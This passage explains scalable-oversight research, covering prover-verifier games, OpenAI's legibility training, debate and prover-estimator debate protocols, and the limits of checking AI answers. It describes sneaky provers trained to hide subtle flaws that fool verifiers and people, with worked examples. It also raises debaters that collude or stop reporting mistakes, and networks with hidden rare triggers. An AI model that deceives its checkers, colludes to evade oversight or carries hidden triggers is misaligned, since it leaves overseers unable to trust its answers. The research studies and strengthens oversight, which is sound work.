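*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks, a verifier and a more powerful prover. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and scores well when it is right. The prover sends the verifier a message about the question and scores well whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that is wrong. The prover is therefore trained to help the verifier when the true answer is yes and to mislead it when the true answer is no, so the verifier can benefit from a message only to the extent that it can check it.

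In one task, a verifier network must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover network sends the coordinates of a plus, and the verifier checks that spot. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it.

Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier to be sound against every prover. They also wanted it to be complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the true answer is yes. Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on which player chooses its strategy first.

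| Order of choices | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is sound and complete |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the question | Sound and complete methods are equilibria, but so is a verifier that ignores all messages |
| Prover chooses first | The prover does best by sending messages that contain no information |
| Verifier sees the question before choosing | The verifier can adopt a rule that gives the right answer to that one question and checks nothing |

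The verifier's rule works best when the verifier commits to it, much as FairBot(k) commits to its own. Once the rule is fixed, the prover's best response is to supply whatever evidence the rule accepts. The verifier also has to train with dishonest provers, because verifiers trained only with helpful ones were easy to deceive.

### Training a large model to convince a small one

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. The prover solved grade-school word problems and explained its steps, and the verifier scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Both models were from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

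*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that OpenAI researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answer, for comparison. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions.

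The training meant to prevent this gives the prover two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is told to hide a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Each round has two phases.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
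2. The prover learns to write solutions that the new verifier scores highly, which should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

Both models are then reset to their original weights, and the latest solutions are added to the mixture for the next round, so the next verifier trains on any tricks that fooled the previous one.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. In the helpful role, if the solution that scored 2 is correct, the prover gains 1.5, the amount by which that solution beat the average. If the solution that scored 1 is wrong, the prover loses 0.5. It loses 1 for each of the two solutions below the average, whether or not they are correct. In the sneaky role, the prover instead loses reward for correct solutions above the average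 and gains it for incorrect ones.

The deceptive solutions became subtler as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a checker has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

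As the rounds went on, new sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifiers. From the second round on, a verifier one hundredth the prover's size resisted three kinds of attack for as long as they ran. The verifier may still be unsound, because the tests measure how long an attacker needs to find a convincing falsehood and cannot rule out that one exists.

The size of the verifier mattered too.

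| Verifier's initial training compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Helpful provers improve, and sneaky provers take longer to succeed |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and verifiers that do not become harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out that better training settings would help in both cases.

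To test whether the training also helped people, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 participants, again with a limit of 45 seconds. Participants became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. Text that a small model could check was also easier for people to check, even though the training used no human judgements of legibility.

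The evidence about deliberate deception comes from a pilot study with ten people, whose accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as the model's training progressed. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired. If the result holds up, the training that makes honest explanations easier to judge also produces a model better at misleading people.

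### The accuracy lost for legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness.

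Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some of the loss came from making one model find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee split the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier and must keep the same answer. During training, a sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing. The honest translator loses reward when it explains a wrong answer convincingly, so training gives it no incentive to hide the solver's mistakes.

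They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Kim and Lee note that the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may be another reason that game did so badly here. They did not test the translations on people, so the evidence that the translations are more legible comes from the verifier's scores and from reading samples.

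A translator makes an answer easier to check but makes it harder to learn about the solver, because the translator's explanation can be valid even if the solver reached the answer by a completely different route or by luck. This is harmless if someone needs only that answer, but someone who wants to predict the solver's next answer has learned little about how the solver works.

### Short explanations and legible ones

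FairBot(k) needs a short proof. Unlike a formal proof, which cannot leave out a step, an explanation in ordinary language can be shortened by cutting either repetition or steps that the checker needs.

Shorter reasoning is often more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts by the same model at the same question. In its mathematics tests, choosing the shortest attempt instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. These accuracy figures don't show whether a weaker checker could confirm that the answers are right.

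Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weak one. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from twelve models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave two small models increasingly long opening sections of each piece and recorded how often each model could finish the problem correctly. Reasoning that consists only of "the answer is 5" is as short as possible, but it doesn't help the reader until the answer appears.

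| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The models with the longest reasoning were generally the most useful to weaker readers. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average and ranked second, while Gemma 3 12B wrote 686 and ranked seventh. The ranking stayed similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length doesn't explain all of it. The table only partly supports their conclusion that the most accurate models are the least legible. GPT-OSS-120B fits that pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among both the most accurate models and the most useful to weaker readers.

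The ranking hardly changed when a model with 1 billion parameters replaced one with 3.8 billion as the reader. So if one piece of reasoning helps a weak model more than another does, it tends to help a weaker model more too. The two models may still not understand it equally well, since scrambling the names in a program hurt some models much more than others.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. The results differed by subject.

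- **Mathematics:** The small models caught more errors, and raised fewer false alarms, when the reasoning came from models that ranked high for usefulness.
- **Logic puzzles:** They raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more errors.
- **Science:** Usefulness made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that the small models lacked facts they needed, which no amount of explained reasoning could supply.

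The logic result matters most to a checker deciding whether to rely on someone else. With fewer false alarms, the checker rejects fewer good arguments but still accepts as many bad ones. None of the reasoning came from a model trained to deceive its reader, so the tests do not show how well legible reasoning would protect against such a model.

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), study participants found long reasoning overwhelming, but they also lost track of it when it jumped abruptly between steps. A similar pattern appears when a checker writes its own reasoning. The 1-billion-parameter model in *ThinknCheck* (2026), which checks claims against evidence, was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. With very short reasoning, it tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the evidence, and with very long reasoning, it rejected too many true ones. Harder cases also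 led to longer reasoning, so the length itself may not have caused the errors.

Cutting repetition from an explanation therefore probably helps a checker, as long as the explanation keeps the steps that the checker cannot fill in for itself. Compact proofs about neural networks involve a related trade-off, since shorter ones usually guarantee less.

### Letting an opponent choose the step to check

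A checker that cannot follow a whole argument may still be able to judge one step of it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each trying to expose the other's mistakes.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of such a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the answer is the output of a logic circuit with 2^20 (about a million) gates, each of which combines two bits into one.

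1. The first debater writes down the output of every gate.
2. The second debater either accepts the computation or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of 2^20 takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's two inputs and its claimed output, and checks that one gate.

For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in all. With s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit. If the final output is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, and an honest opponent can point to it. An opponent who objects when every gate is right fails once the judge checks the gate they named. A random audit of a single gate would find a lone error about once in a million attempts.

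### Doubly-efficient debate

The 23-bit result puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already shown that an honest debater can win without unlimited compute, even against an opponent that has it. Its debates are "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

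Suppose deciding a question takes T steps. Some steps require a human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, and each question put to the human is at most l symbols long. The debate uses cross-examination, which puts questions to separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The theorem has one version for judgements that are always the same and another for judgements that vary from person to person. The table omits constant factors.

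| | Fixed judgements | Varying judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | T log T | K² T log T |
| Judge's computing time | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Human judgements needed | A fixed number | K² |
| Chance that the judge reaches the right verdict | Certain | At least 3/5 |

K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most 1 percentage point, that of the final answer shifts by less than K points. When K is small, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. When K is as large as the square root of T, K² equals T and the saving disappears. A single debate has only a 3/5 chance of reaching the right verdict, but taking the majority verdict of 101 separate debates raises the chance to about 98 per cent.

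Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One AI system does the review and records every decision. When it excludes a study as flawed, it also predicts how many people would agree, say three quarters. The other system can stop the debate at any decision and challenge the prediction. If it challenges this one, human raters judge the exclusion, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

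A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the required work grows and did not try to make it practical. Their Lean version uses different constants.

The theorem also requires the first system to write out an argument so complete that people could in principle check all of it. The honest debater must predict human judgements accurately, and the protocol does not handle questions on which people are systematically wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similarly efficient protocols that, where they apply, would need only one prover and no opponent.

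### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out the complete argument can take far too long. In a recursive debate, the first debater instead splits a claim into a few smaller claims, the opponent picks the one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is easy to judge. This saves a lot of work, but it fails if the opponent can tell that the argument is wrong but not where the error is.

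Suppose a debater claims that 8,023, the product of 71 and 113, is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent wins by choosing the range that contains 71, then a smaller range within it, and so on. If the number is instead the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, no known method can factor it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A fast test can still show that the number is not prime. Both debaters then know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which, so the opponent has to guess and will almost certainly lose.

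Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem also arose in earlier debate experiments. It proposes changing the opponent's task so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
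2. The prover splits the claim into q smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that claim.
4. After d rounds of splitting, human judgement settles the last claim.

In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of an error or inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities, with larger gains for larger errors, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

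Suppose the prover makes ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover has to choose one blindly, so it probably picks a true claim, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, so it gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it cannot find itself.

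### What prover-estimator debate assumes

The main theorem guarantees that an honest prover can win and that a dishonest one does worse on average. For the honest prover to win, it must, for most questions, be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each smaller claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

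For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the conclusion is 4-stable however many studies there are. But if a conclusion requires all of 100 claims to be true, one error overturns it, and ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on every part, and suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean instead.

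Under these assumptions, an honest prover gets an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions. For any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance for error. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the honest prover gets at least 1/4,096. A prover that is right half the time gets at most 1/8,192 plus η. The bound on the average doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can cause the protocol to reject a true answer but doesn't help a dishonest prover. Like FairBot(k), the protocol errs towards refusal.

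Stability also reduces the number of debates that training needs before the reward begins to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. If the opponent in an ordinary recursive debate picks claims at random, with ten smaller claims per round and five rounds, it takes about 10^5 debates to find one flaw. With ρ equal to 4, the new protocol needs about 4^5, or roughly 1,000, leaving out constants. But the bound on the estimator's computation is proportional to

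q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. Each extra claim per round multiplies this by more than eight. A conclusion cannot change unless at least one of the smaller claims does, so ρ never has to be larger than q, and the saving is large only when q is well above ρ. Stable arguments with many parts therefore save the most debates but require the most work from the estimator.

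The guarantee also holds only on average over a range of questions, so it may fail on a question that a dishonest party chooses. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the right answers in advance, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The theorem has changed since 2025. The first version defined stability incorrectly, and the corrected proof dates from July 2026.

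### From a justified answer to future conduct

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that programs that test code or proofs can give a certain verdict on each candidate they receive but cannot decide about every possible candidate. In logic, a Σ₁ claim, such as "this statement has a proof", needs only one example to confirm it. A Π₁ claim, such as "this system never does anything unsafe", covers every case, so one counterexample can refute it but no number of examples can confirm it.

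In the OpenAI experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions. A person could have checked thousands of helpful solutions, found every one correct and clearly explained, and still not known what the model would produce under other instructions. Legible answers are evidence of how the model behaves under similar conditions, which its owner can change.

Even without deception, a model that explains its answers well in one setting may not do so in another. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school problems with reasoning that belonged to other, unrelated problems. The models still got 82 per cent of answers right on familiar kinds of problem, although they never produced a valid chain of reasoning. For models trained on valid reasoning, the link between correct answers and valid reasoning weakened on unfamiliar problems.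 A checker that trusted these models' explanations on familiar problems would have less reason to trust them on unfamiliar ones.

The checking procedure does carry over. A checker can require a new explanation for every answer, much as the Airlock requires a new proof for every action. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version of this called Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer. The verifier is sound against any prover, so retraining the model to deceive would not help it pass false answers. The model's training affects only its ability to convince the verifier of true answers. A verifier that is itself a trained neural network, like OpenAI's, offers no such guarantee.

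Debate depends on an opponent that keeps pointing out flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to judge disputes during training but not after deployment, when users would accept an answer unless the second system pointed out a flaw. Those users are relying on the second system's future conduct, and the theorem guarantees a correct verdict only if the honest side follows its strategy. If the two systems colluded, or if the second stopped looking for mistakes, its silence would not be evidence that the answer was correct.

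Debaters could also argue directly about a commitment, such as the claim that a neural network never defects against a cooperative opponent. The opposing debater could refute this with a single input on which the network defects. But if the network's owner has hidden a rare trigger, an honest debater may be no more able to find it than to factor a very large number. The claim also requires every range of inputs to be safe, so splitting it into q ranges gives a ρ of q. Prover-estimator debate would then need about q^d debates, roughly one for each of the smallest ranges, which would save little work over checking them all.
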